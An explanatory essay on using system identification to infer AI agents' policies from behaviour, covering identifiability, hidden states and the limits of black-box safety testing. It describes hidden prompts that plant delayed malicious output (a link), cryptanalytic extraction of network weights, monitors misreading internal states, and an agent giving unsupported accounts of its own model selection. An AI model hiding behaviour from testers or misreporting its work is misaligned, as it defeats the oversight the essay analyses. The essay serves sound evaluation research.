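# Inferring an agent's policy from its behaviour: what system identification can and cannot establish

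## What it means to identify an agent from its behaviour

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds models of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. Engineers use it when the physics is too complicated to give usable equations. For example, they shake an aircraft wing or vary the flow into a water tank, record the response, and look for a formula that reproduces it. Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, traces the name to a 1956 paper by the control theorist Lotfi Zadeh.

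Testing an AI agent from outside is much like system identification. Evaluators send it inputs and watch what it does. Often they cannot inspect its internals, and when they can, nobody yet knows how to interpret them fully. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) argue that evaluators should study AI agents as behavioural scientists study their subjects, by observing them, perturbing them and interpreting what they do. Their research agenda includes methods for recovering an agent's decision strategy from its sequence of actions, which is close to what system identification does.

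### A dosing agent

Take an agent that sets the dose of a drug. At each step it receives a reading, say how far a patient's blood sugar stands above its target, and gives a dose according to the rule

a(t) = 0.6 u(t) + 0.3 u(t−1)

Here t counts the steps, a(t) is the dose at step t, u(t) is the present reading and u(t−1) is the reading one step earlier. The numbers 0.6 and 0.3 are fixed weights: each unit of the present reading adds 0.6 units to the dose, and each unit of the previous reading adds 0.3. Suppose the readings are 10, 20 and 10, and the reading before them was 0. Then:

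- a(1) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 6
- a(2) = 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 15
- a(3) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 12

The readings are the agent's inputs and the doses are its outputs. A reading of 10 led to a dose of 6 at step 1 and 12 at step 3 because the dose also depends on an earlier reading. An agent's state is whatever it carries from its past that affects its future actions. This agent's state is a single number, the previous reading.

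An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history of inputs. The dosing agent's policy is the equation above, which covers even histories that no patient will ever produce. For example, if the reading jumped from 10 to 50, the dose would be 33. This is a disposition, meaning what an agent would do in some situation, whether or not that situation arises.

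The agent is a black box to an investigator who can give it readings and watch the doses but cannot examine its internal workings. *Black-Box System (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the systems-engineering encyclopedia SEBoK, takes its definition from W. Ross Ashby's 1956 introduction to cybernetics, so the idea is as old as Zadeh's name for the field.

### The four steps

How would someone who did not know the weights find them?

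Identification begins with designing the experiment, which means choosing the inputs. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, advise covering the whole range in which anyone intends to use the model, because the model will reflect only the behaviour that the experiment brought out. In the dosing case, the readings 10, 20, 10 are enough.

The investigator next chooses a model class, the set of candidate models assumed, before testing, to contain the true one or a good approximation. Here it could be every rule of the form a(t) = b₀ u(t) + b₁ u(t−1), with the two weights unknown. Some such assumption is unavoidable because data contain accidents as well as regularities, and Ljung writes that to avoid being fooled one must "meet the data with a prejudice of some sort". But the prejudice can be wrong. If the investigator assumed an agent without memory, a(t) = b u(t),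 the closest fit to the three doses would be b = 0.8, which predicts 8, 16 and 8 where the agent gave 6, 15 and 12. More data of the same sort would make the estimate of b more precise, but the rule would still be wrong.

Fitting means choosing the member of the class that agrees best with the record. With two weights and no noise, simple algebra gives the weights. The first dose gives 10 b₀ = 6, so b₀ = 0.6. The second gives 20 × 0.6 + 10 b₁ = 15, so b₁ = 0.3. When the outputs are noisy, one usually chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

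The last step is validation on fresh data. The model correctly predicts the third dose, 12, which was not used in the fit. A stricter test would use readings unlike the earlier ones, such as 5 followed by 30, for which the model predicts 19.5. Agreement with the data used for fitting is weak evidence, because a flexible enough class of models can fit nearly any data. By Ljung's standard formula, with N data points and d adjustable weights, the expected squared error on fresh data is about (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times the error on the data used for fitting. With 20 points, this factor is about 1.2 for 2 weights and 3 for 10 weights.

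If the model fails, the investigator changes the class or the experiment and repeats the steps. AI agents can now run much of this loop themselves. In *ASIA*, Piga and Forgione (2026) had a language model identify the flight dynamics of a small drone. It built its models from three recorded flights, one with swept-frequency commands, one with random commands and one with abrupt reversals. The final test used a fourth flight along smooth curves. They list leakage of test information into the search among the limitations. *ASPIRE* (2026), a similar platform, prevents its agent from accessing the test data. The most frequent flaw, found in nine models, was that the agent made inaccurate or unsupported claims about how it had selected the model's structure. Held-out data can test a model's predictions but do much less to check such claims.

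### The map, the mechanism and the labels

Weights that predict well may or may not be what the investigator was after. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wrote a forum post inspired by system identification, *Learning human preferences*, that separates three things one might want to know about an agent:

- The full input-output map, which predicts the output in any circumstances. He calls this black-box knowledge, and it is the same thing as the policy.
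- The mechanism, meaning the algorithm that produces those outputs (white-box knowledge).
- The mechanism with its parts labelled, so that one module counts as "beliefs" and another as "preferences" (structured white-box knowledge).

For the dosing agent, the map is the equation. The mechanism might be a memory cell, two multiplications and an addition. A labelled version might add that the memory cell holds the agent's belief about how the patient's condition will change. Armstrong observes that complete access at one of these levels gives complete knowledge at that level, and that problems arise when someone tries to use it to learn about the next.

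Safety evaluations make claims of all these kinds, and the claims need different amounts of evidence. The claim that an agent can do something needs the least. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability, roughly, as something a system would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. A model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon and still decline to. A few successes are enough to establish a capability, even if the rest of the agent's policy remains unknown.

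A claim about propensity, such as "this agent does not delete files without asking", covers every situation of the relevant kind, tested or not. Establishing it requires knowing how the agent behaves in all of those situations. Testers know this for only some of them, so they assume that behaviour on test inputs reliably predicts behaviour in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) states this assumption and challenges it.

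It is harder still to show that an agent lacks an ability. If a dosing agent always gives 0.6 u(t), the record shows that it does not use the previous reading, but not that it is unable to. An agent that remembers the previous reading can ignore it, whereas an agent without memory cannot behave as if it had one. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a general version of this asymmetry for the distinctions an agent can draw between inputs. Tests can establish a lower bound on what it distinguishes but never an upper bound. A safety case that argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model would use the ability in tests if it had it.

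If someone had an agent's complete map from inputs to outputs, knowing the mechanism would not improve their predictions of its current behaviour, though it might help predict its behaviour after further training. Nobody has the complete map for a large model, so the mechanism helps predict what the model will do on untested inputs. Suppose two agents refuse the same hundred harmful requests, one because it detects the harm and the other because it matches a list of words. They may well respond differently to the next harmful request if it uses none of those words. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues in Aristotelian terms that outputs under sampled conditions do not determine which dispositions produced them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that the gap between what models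 do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models grow.

Claims that an agent "lies" or "wants" something depend on labels for its inner workings. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a language model, tests for lapses in honesty, which it defines as outputs that contradict the model's own knowledge. Counting these lapses requires first deciding what the model knows, which is a label on its inner workings, even though the report classes the test under propensities, a term that sounds like it describes the policy alone. Goals are harder still, because very different goals can fit the same policy.

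### Three ways for an inference to fail

Even with a suitable model class, a behavioural test can leave a question open for any of three reasons, which call for different remedies.

More than one agent may fit the same behaviour. Suppose one dosing agent stores the previous reading and multiplies it by 0.3 when it computes the next dose, while another multiplies the reading immediately and stores the product. After a reading of 20, the first has 20 in memory and the second has 6. They give the same doses for every possible sequence of readings, so they are observationally equivalent. To determine which agent is present, an investigator has to inspect its internal workings or rely on an assumption that doesn't come from its behaviour.

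An agent's behaviour may not have been tested under varied enough conditions to identify its policy, even if better tests could. Suppose the patient's reading has stood at 10 since before the record began, and every dose is 9. We can then infer only that the weights on the current and previous readings add up to 0.9. Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 fit perfectly, as do 0.9 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.7. More doses of 9 at the same reading would not distinguish these candidates, but a single jump in the reading from 10 to 20 would, because they predict doses of 15, 18 and 11 respectively. Engineers have an exact condition, called persistent excitation, for when inputs vary enough to distinguish all the models in a class.

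Identification can also fail because there are too few data, even when the tests are good. If the agent's doses fluctuate at random, the first might be 7 instead of 6 while the second is still 15. The algebra that gave 0.6 and 0.3 would then give 0.7 and 0.1. Repeating the tests helps in this case, because if the fluctuations are independent and average to zero, the typical error in the mean of a hundred runs is one tenth of that in a single run.

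A larger test set fixes a shortage of data. It fixes poorly chosen tests only if the added tests differ from the old ones in the right way, and it doesn't help with observational equivalence. People who test AI systems sometimes use a larger test set to address all three problems.

### From engineering plants to language models

The dosing agent is a toy, and the systems that evaluators worry about produce text, but the comparison still holds formally. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes a language model that reasons in writing as a stochastic dynamical system, with the prompt as its initial state and each run as one sampled trajectory. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) specifies the parts for an agent. A function cuts or summarises the agent's history until it fits the model's context window, and the resulting text is the agent's state. The model then writes a reply from a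 fixed vocabulary, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the state and the tokens already written. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a reply with probability 0.36. A parser, which is a small fixed program, then extracts the action from the reply. Many replies can contain the same action, so the action's probability is the sum of those replies' probabilities.

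Identifying an agent requires deciding which system is under test. Mahran notes two natural boundaries, the bare model and the deployed system with its prompt template, tools and sampling procedure, and changing any of those makes a different system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young base their criticism of questionnaire-style safety tests on this distinction. Such a test gives the bare model a short description of a dilemma and asks what it would do. The deployed agent would encounter the same dilemma scattered through chat messages, emails and file listings, with nobody pointing it out, and would act through tools. Users of the questionnaire therefore identify one system on one kind of input and draw conclusions about another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether the results transfer is an open empirical question.

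Evaluators have some advantages over engineers. An engineer can't rewind a chemical plant, but an evaluator can start a fresh copy of the model for each test and write its entire input, including an invented past. An evaluator testing the dosing agent could present any pair of previous and present readings directly, without waiting for a patient to produce them. Evaluators can also repeat runs, and can do so exactly if they control the random seed. Mahran's theory relies on these advantages, since it counts the seed as part of the input and assumes that no state passes from one test to the next. An agent that keeps notes or a cache between sessions breaks that assumption unless someone wipes them.

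Random sampling makes the third kind of failure routine. A single run shows one draw from the policy, but identifying the policy requires the probability of each action. If an agent takes some action in 30 of 100 runs on the same prompt, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 21 to 39 per cent. Access to the model's token probabilities can remove the problem in small cases. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied agents that only had to choose a name, at a fixed position in the reply, based on a limited memory. It computed the choice probabilities for every possible memory state and ran its simulations from the stored table, which gives an agent's complete policy at a given sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the choices are).

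Nobody will write out a table of responses to every possible prompt for an agent in ordinary use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just twenty tokens. Text is also discrete, which makes it hard to infer untested responses from tested ones. If a smooth system is tested at readings of 10 and 20, its response at 15 probably lies between the two measured responses. Two prompts have no midpoint in this sense, and inserting the word "not" can reverse what an agent does.

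The most serious difficulty is nonlinearity. Schoukens and Ljung compare a linear model of the same form as the dosing rule, with two successive inputs and two weights, to a nonlinear model of the same two inputs. The linear model is a flat plane, and a few points determine it everywhere, which is why two doses were enough to predict the response to an untried reading of 50. The nonlinear model can be a surface of any shape, so measurements in one region can't be used to predict it elsewhere. They advise never extrapolating unless physical insight supplies the shape of the surface. Language models are strongly nonlinear, and there is no established physics of them to supply that shape.

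## What unlimited data would still leave open

If an evaluator could test an agent on every possible input and record its outputs without noise, poorly chosen tests and insufficient data would no longer be problems. The only remaining obstacle would be observational equivalence, where different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. For several classes of model, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much of the mechanism this leaves undetermined.

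### Identifiability

Give the dosing agent's memory cell its own equation, writing x(t) for what the cell holds:

x(t+1) = b u(t)
a(t) = 0.6 u(t) + c x(t)

The number b sets how strongly the agent writes a reading into memory, and c sets how strongly the stored value affects the dose. A reading of 1 adds bc to the next dose, and b and c have no other effect. We can therefore learn from the doses that bc = 0.3, but not what b and c are separately. The pairs b = 1, c = 0.3 and b = 3, c = 0.1 both fit perfectly.

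In general, a model class has parameters, written θ, and each value of θ produces one input-output map, written f_θ. The parameters are identifiable if this correspondence is one-to-one:

if f_θ = f_θ′, then θ = θ′

In the example, the product of b and c is identifiable, but b and c individually are not. Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström named this property structural identifiability in 1970. It depends on the form of the equations and on what the investigator can set and measure, so the investigator can check it before running any experiment. A well-known model of blood-sugar regulation fails the check in the same way as the memory cell. Someone who measures only glucose can learn the product of the body's sensitivity to insulin and the rate at which its cells secrete insulin, but not either value separately.

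A parameter can also be identifiable only locally. Take an agent with two memories of its input, one that halves at each step and one that loses a tenth:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.9 x₂(t) + u(t)
y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

Any small change to the two rates changes the outputs, but swapping the rates does not. The rates are therefore identifiable locally but not globally, because global identifiability requires that no other values give the same outputs.

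Practical identifiability is stricter because it allows for noise and limited data. If the rates were 0.89 and 0.90, perfect data would distinguish this agent from one whose memories both keep 0.895. But after a single input of 1, both agents' outputs start at 2 and never differ by more than about 0.0013. Slight noise hides that difference unless the experimenter repeats the test an enormous number of times.

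### One behaviour, many internal states

The two-memory agent belongs to a large family, the linear state models:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)
y(t) = C x(t)

Here the state x is a list of n numbers. A is a square table of numbers, or matrix, whose entry in row i and column j gives how strongly the jth number in the state affects the ith number one step later. B lists how strongly the input affects each number in the state, and C lists how strongly each of those numbers affects the output. For the two-memory agent, A has 0.5 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and B and C consist of ones. This family of models also matters outside engineering. Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth (2026) point out in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* that these models are special cases of recurrent neural networks and of the newer state-space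 networks.

We can describe the same state in different coordinates. Let T be any invertible matrix, meaning one that mixes the state's components in a way that another matrix, T⁻¹, can undo.

1. Define a new state z(t) = T x(t), so that x(t) = T⁻¹ z(t).
2. Multiply the first equation by T. This gives z(t+1) = TA x(t) + TB u(t), which equals TAT⁻¹ z(t) + TB u(t).
3. Substitute for x in the second equation, which gives y(t) = CT⁻¹ z(t).

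The result is another linear state model, with TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ in place of A, B and C, and it behaves the same way as the first. If both start from zero and receive a single input of 1, the first model's output after k steps is CA^(k−1)B. The second model's is CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)^(k−1)TB, which also equals CA^(k−1)B because each T⁻¹ cancels with the T next to it. These numbers, which engineers call Markov parameters, determine the response to every other input sequence.

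For the two-memory agent, take the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂ as the new states. The equations become:

s(t+1) = 0.7 s(t) − 0.2 d(t) + 2 u(t)
d(t+1) = −0.2 s(t) + 0.7 d(t)
y(t) = s(t)

An input of 1 produces the outputs 2, 1.4 and 1.06 under either description. But the first describes two separate memories that both receive the input, while the second describes two memories that influence each other, only one of which receives it. No behavioural test can determine which of these the agent contains. If someone fitted the second model and concluded that two of the agent's internal quantities inhibit each other, that conclusion would come from their choice of coordinates.

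Both versions have two states and the same rates, 0.5 and 0.9, which can be calculated from either matrix. A model with n states, one input and one output has n² + 2n numbers in A, B and C. The choice of T accounts for n² of them, so behaviour fixes 2n quantities. With 100 states, the matrices contain 10,200 numbers and behaviour fixes only 200 quantities. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman proved in the early 1960s that T is the only ambiguity, provided the model has no superfluous states.

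More data cannot narrow the choice of T, because every choice makes exactly the same predictions. It does narrow the gap between a fitted model's error on its own record and its true prediction error. Petreczky and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the length of the record, so a hundred times more data cuts it to about a tenth.

### States that tests cannot see

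Kalman's proviso about superfluous states matters for safety. His decomposition theorem shows that any linear model can be written in coordinates that divide its states into four groups, according to whether inputs can affect them and whether they affect the outputs. If the system starts from rest, its responses depend only on the states that inputs can affect and that also affect the outputs.

Keep the two memories from before, but let the output depend on the first alone:

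x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.9 x₂(t) + u(t)
y(t) = x₁(t)

Inputs reach x₂, but x₂ affects neither y nor x₁. After an input of 1, the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, the same as they would be without x₂. Ten steps after the first output, y has fallen to 0.001 while x₂ is still 0.35. If x₂ were multiplied by 1.2 at each step instead of 0.9, it would reach about 9,100 after fifty steps, and the outputs would be the same. An investigator with unlimited data would recover a one-state model that predicts y perfectly.

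Suppose this agent sets drug doses, and the hospital gives it a tool for ordering the drug from the pharmacy. The agent orders the amount y₂ = x₂, so the hidden state affects its behaviour from the first order onwards. No one could have predicted the orders from any record of its doses. The earlier tests were accurate, but they described the agent when the dose was its only output.

Evaluators can partly solve this problem for language models, though not in the linear example. Language models call most tools by writing text, so evaluators can describe a tool that doesn't exist yet, return invented results and watch what the model does. They can then observe the second output before deployment, as long as someone has thought of the tool by then.

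Another difficulty is that inputs cannot affect some states. A manufacturer's fixed setting may influence every output, so a tester can see its effect but cannot vary it to learn what other values would do. A user who cannot change a language model's hidden instructions is in a similar position.

### The weights of neural networks

Identifiability results for neural networks with millions of weights are much better than one might expect, given that a dosing rule with only three parameters can be unidentifiable. Nonlinearity makes untested responses hard to predict, but it also leaves kinks and curves in the network's input-output map that reveal the parts that produced them.

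A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Reordering the units in a hidden layer never changes a network's behaviour, and neither does multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that if the input and every hidden layer are at least two units wide, there is an open set of weights for which no other ambiguity exists. "Open" means that sufficiently small changes to such weights preserve this property. Rescaling leaves one parameter undetermined for each hidden unit, so if a network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, its behaviour can fix 10 independent quantities, although it has 13 parameters.

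The "most" in the title refers to architectures. The theorem does not establish that most weight settings within an architecture are identifiable, and Grillo and Montúfar leave open how large the identifiable set is. They also construct networks whose weights are ambiguous even though no unit can be removed without changing the function. In these networks, two units in the last hidden layer are active for every input. Such units never produce a kink, so they act like a small linear model, and an invertible matrix can mix them just as T mixes states.

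Older results cover smooth units. According to Grillo and Montúfar, Charles Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which the function computed by a network of tanh units (which squash their input smoothly into the range from −1 to 1) determines even the network's architecture. For units that apply a polynomial, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves identifiability up to reordering in several cases and leaves a general conjecture open. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) then shows that, for almost every polynomial of high enough degree, identifiability in networks without biases fails only when a unit is inactive or two units in a layer duplicate each other.

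Language models also contain attention heads, which average over the tokens of a text, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, give a simple method for recovering one head exactly. Here is a version in which each token is a single number, the head multiplies tokens by v before averaging them, and a token's score is W times that token times the last token:

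- Send the single token 1. With only one token to average, the output is v. Say it is 2.
- Send the tokens 2 and 1. Their values are 4 and 2, so an output of 3.5 means that the first token has weight 0.75 and the second 0.25.
- The logarithm of the ratio of the weights, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, is the difference between the two scores. In this case it equals W.

The method takes about d + d² queries when each token has d numbers, or 10,100 when d is 100. Multiple heads are not identifiable in general. For instance, if two heads have identical scores, any split of their joint contribution produces the same output. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers the separate heads under assumptions that exclude such cases.

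In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) went further and extracted a complete transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, with 1,049,088 parameters. On fresh inputs, their copy's relative error was at most 0.8 per cent when the target computed in a coarse 16-bit format, and about two parts in 10¹⁵ in the finest format. They used less than half a query per parameter, but each query returned 256 numbers, so they had roughly 67 to 120 measurements per parameter. Even so, they did not recover the original weights. An attention head computes its scores from the product QKᵀ of two weight matrices (the raised T means that K's rows and columns are swapped). Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix and compensating in K leaves the product unchanged, so only the product can be recovered. They also could not have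 separated ReLU units that stay on, or stay off, for every permitted input.

The block was synthetic, and Zheng and colleagues knew its architecture. They could send in any list of numbers as a token, up to a size limit, and received the output as numbers, whereas chatbot users send and receive words. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention a 2024 attack on production language models that recovered limited information such as the model's width and its embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

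Other work relaxes these conditions on smaller networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) used only image classifiers' output labels. On networks 16 units wide with four and six hidden layers, it recovered every unit except those that are never or almost never active, and its copies agreed with the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) recovers the depth and layer widths of ReLU networks along with the weights, by guessing dimensions and checking for the traces that a wrong guess leaves. A common objection to identifiability theorems is that they assume a model class nobody would know in practice. This result weakens that objection, though so far only for simple networks.

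Extracting a network's weights is a much more ambitious goal than imitating its behaviour. A second network trained to copy the first's labels may agree with it almost everywhere yet have quite different weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches and caution that agreement in predictions does not identify a network's parameters. They relied on privileged access to gradients and hidden activations to recover weights.

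A finite number of tests can sometimes determine the complete map. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that for networks made of smooth (analytic) functions, with q parameters, almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs is enough. If two such networks agree on those inputs, they agree on all inputs. The theorem assumes that the investigator knows the architecture and reads the outputs with perfect precision. For ReLU networks no finite number is enough, because three units can produce a narrow spike that is zero at every tested input and non-zero somewhere between them. Random tests can still guarantee, with high probability, that any network agreeing on all of them has a small average error, but such a network can still differ by a spike between the tested inputs.

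A tester who can see inside the network needs far fewer tests. A smooth network with ten layers of weights and 100 units at every level has 101,000 parameters, so the theorem requires 202,001 tests. Sarangi and colleagues show that 101 tests are enough for almost all weights if the tester can also record the hidden activations and the units are of a suitable type.

### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

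So far the unknown has been the model. Even with a known model, its state may be unknown, and engineers call the state observable if the outputs determine it. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, ask whether language models are observable. (The "feelings" of the title are internal histories that the output does not reveal, a definition they offer partly in jest.)

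An ordinary language model generates each token from the text in its context window, then appends the token to that text. This text is its entire state, so anyone who has the weights and sees all of the text can recompute every internal activation. A transcript is therefore compatible with exactly one internal history. Even an observer who starts late and sees only the model's output will know the full state once that output fills the window, because it will have displaced all earlier text.

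The argument fails if the provider adds text that the user cannot see. Liu and colleagues gave two small open models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, a hundred different one-token hidden prompts, each followed by an ordinary sentence from the user. The models always chose their most probable next token. After up to 100 visible tokens, the largest group of hidden prompts with identical output was about 35 per cent of the total for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B.

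Another experiment comes closer to hidden reasoning. At each step, a blend of the model's m most probable next tokens was stored in a memory slot hidden from the user. The user knew the slot's initial contents, and only m, a number from 1 to 20, was secret. Up to 80 per cent of the possible values of m produced the same visible text with GPT-2, and up to 30 per cent did with LLaMA-2-7B.

These percentages partly reflect weak tests. Two hidden prompts that produce the same answer to one question may produce different answers to another. When Liu and colleagues optimized the user's prompt to tell 1,000 hidden prompts apart in GPT-2, the largest indistinguishable group fell to 1 per cent. Their optimized prompt was a list of numbers rather than words, so an ordinary user could not have typed it. It remains unknown whether a better one would separate all the hidden prompts.

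They also showed that a hidden state can have no effect on a model's output at first and then change it later. They built a hidden prompt for LLaMA-2-7B and asked the model whether large language models are dangerous. The first sentence of the answer was identical to the one it would have given with a harmless prompt, but the second directed the reader to a link. Building such prompts took less than ten minutes on consumer graphics cards.

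The same argument applies to models that reason in text their users never see. A refusal may follow reasoning about the harm a request could do, or reasoning that the request looks like a test. These two histories can affect later behaviour differently if the reasoning stays in the context window, but not if the provider deletes it before the next turn, because both then lead to the same state.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models without hidden prompts cannot serve as Trojan horses. That holds only for secrets kept in the model's state. The weights can also hide behaviour, so an observer who knows all the text a model has processed still cannot tell from it how the model will respond to an untested sentence.

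### The smallest equivalent mechanism

For a linear system, unlimited data from outside determine the smallest state model that reproduces the behaviour, up to the choice of T. (Finite-state machines have a similar reduced form, and estimating the number of states from real data is a separate problem.) The actual system may contain more, as the agent with the hidden x₂ did. With ReLU networks, even the smallest mechanism may not be unique. Grillo and Montúfar give a function of two inputs with three lines of kinks, and for each line they find a network that produces that line in the first layer and the other two in the second, so the function's behaviour does not determine the order of the computation.

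Some safety claims depend only on how an agent maps inputs to outputs. These include any claim about the outputs of an unchanging agent with fixed inputs and outputs. If two such agents respond identically to every input, they do a patient the same harm, even if they differ internally. For example, with readings between 0 and 50, the dosing agent never gives more than 0.9 × 50 = 45 units, whatever b and c are.

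The reply assumes that we know the agent's whole map from inputs to outputs, but real safety claims rest on a sample of it. The real mechanism and its substitute may match on every sampled input and still behave differently on the next one, like the two agents that refused the same hundred requests.

The reply also fails if the claim is about the agent's internals. To monitor a dangerous internal quantity, the designer must know where in the agent it is. A monitor designed on the recovered model and then installed in the real agent might read a mixture of states, because the data don't determine T.

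Unlimited data on an agent's current behaviour would not establish how further training will change it. Suppose two dosing agents have the same map, which depends only on the product bc. One has b = 1 and c = 0.3, and the other has b = 3 and c = 0.1. Both are then trained by gradient descent, which shifts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error, on a task where the error falls as bc gets smaller. If the learning rate times the slope of the error with respect to bc is 0.01, one step subtracts 0.01c from b and 0.01b from c. This lowers bc from 0.3 to 0.289 in the first agent and to 0.210 in the second, so the two now give different doses, although no behavioural test before the update could have told them apart. A safety claim based on the old map therefore no longer applies once training resumes or someone connects a new tool.

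## How varied the test inputs must be

If an agent belongs to a simple enough class of models, we can work out from a short record of its behaviour how it would respond to inputs it never received, provided the recorded inputs varied enough. For linear systems, control engineers know exactly how much variety is needed.

At a constant reading of 1, the dosing agent always gives 0.9, which again determines only the sum of its two weights. If the readings are instead 1, 1 and 0, the second dose is 0.9 and the third is 0.3. The present reading of 0 contributes nothing to the third dose, so b₁ = 0.3. The second dose is the sum of the two weights, so b₀ = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

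To compare the two experiments, write the inputs as a matrix with one row per dose, containing the present reading and then the previous one. The constant reading gives

[ 1  1 ]
[ 1  1 ]

and the readings 1, 1, 0 give

[ 1  1 ]
[ 0  1 ]

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of independent rows we can pick from it, meaning rows where none is a sum of multiples of the others. The first matrix has rank 1 and the second has rank 2. Each independent row supplies one equation for the weights, so two unknown weights require rank 2. A thousand more doses at the constant reading would only repeat the same row, and the first matrix would still have rank 1.

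### Persistent excitation

The same idea works for longer memories. Each run of k consecutive inputs in a record forms one row of a matrix. The input is persistently exciting of order k if this matrix has rank k, the highest rank that k columns allow. If the system receives m inputs at each step, each row has mk numbers and the rank must be mk.

A constant input has order 1, and the readings 1, 1, 0 have order 2. A single sine wave also has order 2 however long it runs, because each value is a fixed combination of the two before it. Yang and Lee (2026) point out in *A note on input signal generators* that each further frequency adds two to the order and a constant offset adds one. They also prove that 2k − 1 readings drawn independently from a uniform distribution have order k with probability 1, which is the highest order possible for an input of that length. A tester of a linear system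 can therefore get enough variety by choosing the inputs at random.

Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025) write in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* that persistent excitation was recognised as a fundamental property in the 1970s, when engineers were studying controllers that adjust themselves while running. The older definition requires the input to vary in every direction, with some minimum energy, within every time window of a fixed length. The definition above requires variety only once, in a finite record, which is enough if the agent stays the same. If a developer keeps updating the agent, tests from last month describe the agent as it was then, so the tester needs something closer to the older condition.

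### One record that contains all the others

The dosing agent's memory is only an earlier input, which the tester can see, but most systems have internal states that nobody observes directly. In 2005, Jan Willems and colleagues proved a theorem about such systems, now known as the fundamental lemma. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) restates it for the linear state models introduced earlier.

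Suppose a linear system has n states and m inputs and is controllable, meaning that inputs can drive its state to any value. Record T steps of its inputs and outputs. Cut the record into overlapping windows of L steps and call them w₁, w₂, …, w_N, where N = T − L + 1. Each window lists L steps of inputs and the L steps of outputs that went with them. If the input is persistently exciting of order n + L, then for every trajectory w of length L that the system could ever produce, there are numbers g₁, …, g_N such that

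w = g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_N w_N

The converse also holds: every such combination is a trajectory that the system could produce.

The dosing agent has one state, so windows of two steps require order 3. Starting from a previous reading of 0, the readings 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 have that order and produce the doses 0, 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0. The record contains four windows:

- readings 0, 0 with doses 0, 0
- readings 0, 1 with doses 0, 0.6
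- readings 1, 0 with doses 0.6, 0.3
- readings 0, 0 with doses 0.3, 0

In this example, the agent has just answered a reading of 5 with a dose of 9, and the next reading will be 30. Thirty times the second window plus five times the third gives readings of 5 and 30 and doses of 3 and 19.5. The first dose should be 9, so we add twenty times the fourth window, which raises the first dose by 6 and changes nothing else. The predicted next dose is 19.5, which matches the rule. We made this prediction without working out the weights or choosing coordinates for the state, so the ambiguity in the matrices A, B and C does not arise.

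The condition requires variety over n + L steps, although each window is only L steps long, because the windows must differ in their starting states as well as their inputs. A window depends on mL input numbers and on the n numbers that describe the state at its start, so the possible windows form a space of mL + n dimensions. The record has to contain that many independent windows. Variety over L steps provides enough different inputs. The starting state depends on earlier inputs, and the extra n steps of variety ensure that it also takes enough different values.

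The minimum length of the experiment follows by counting. For order k, the input matrix has T − k + 1 rows and mk columns. It cannot have rank mk unless it has at least mk rows, so T − k + 1 ≥ mk, which gives T ≥ (m + 1)k − 1. With k = n + L, the shortest possible record has

T = (m + 1)(n + L) − 1

steps. For one input, four states and windows of six steps, that is 2 × 10 − 1 = 19.

Windows of modest length are enough to predict behaviour over any period. A system's lag is the number of steps of inputs and outputs needed to work out its state. The dosing agent's lag is 1, because one reading and the dose that followed reveal what the agent remembered. Windows longer than the lag are enough to work out the state and predict the next output, and repeating that step extends the prediction indefinitely.

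### Shorter experiments and what they assume

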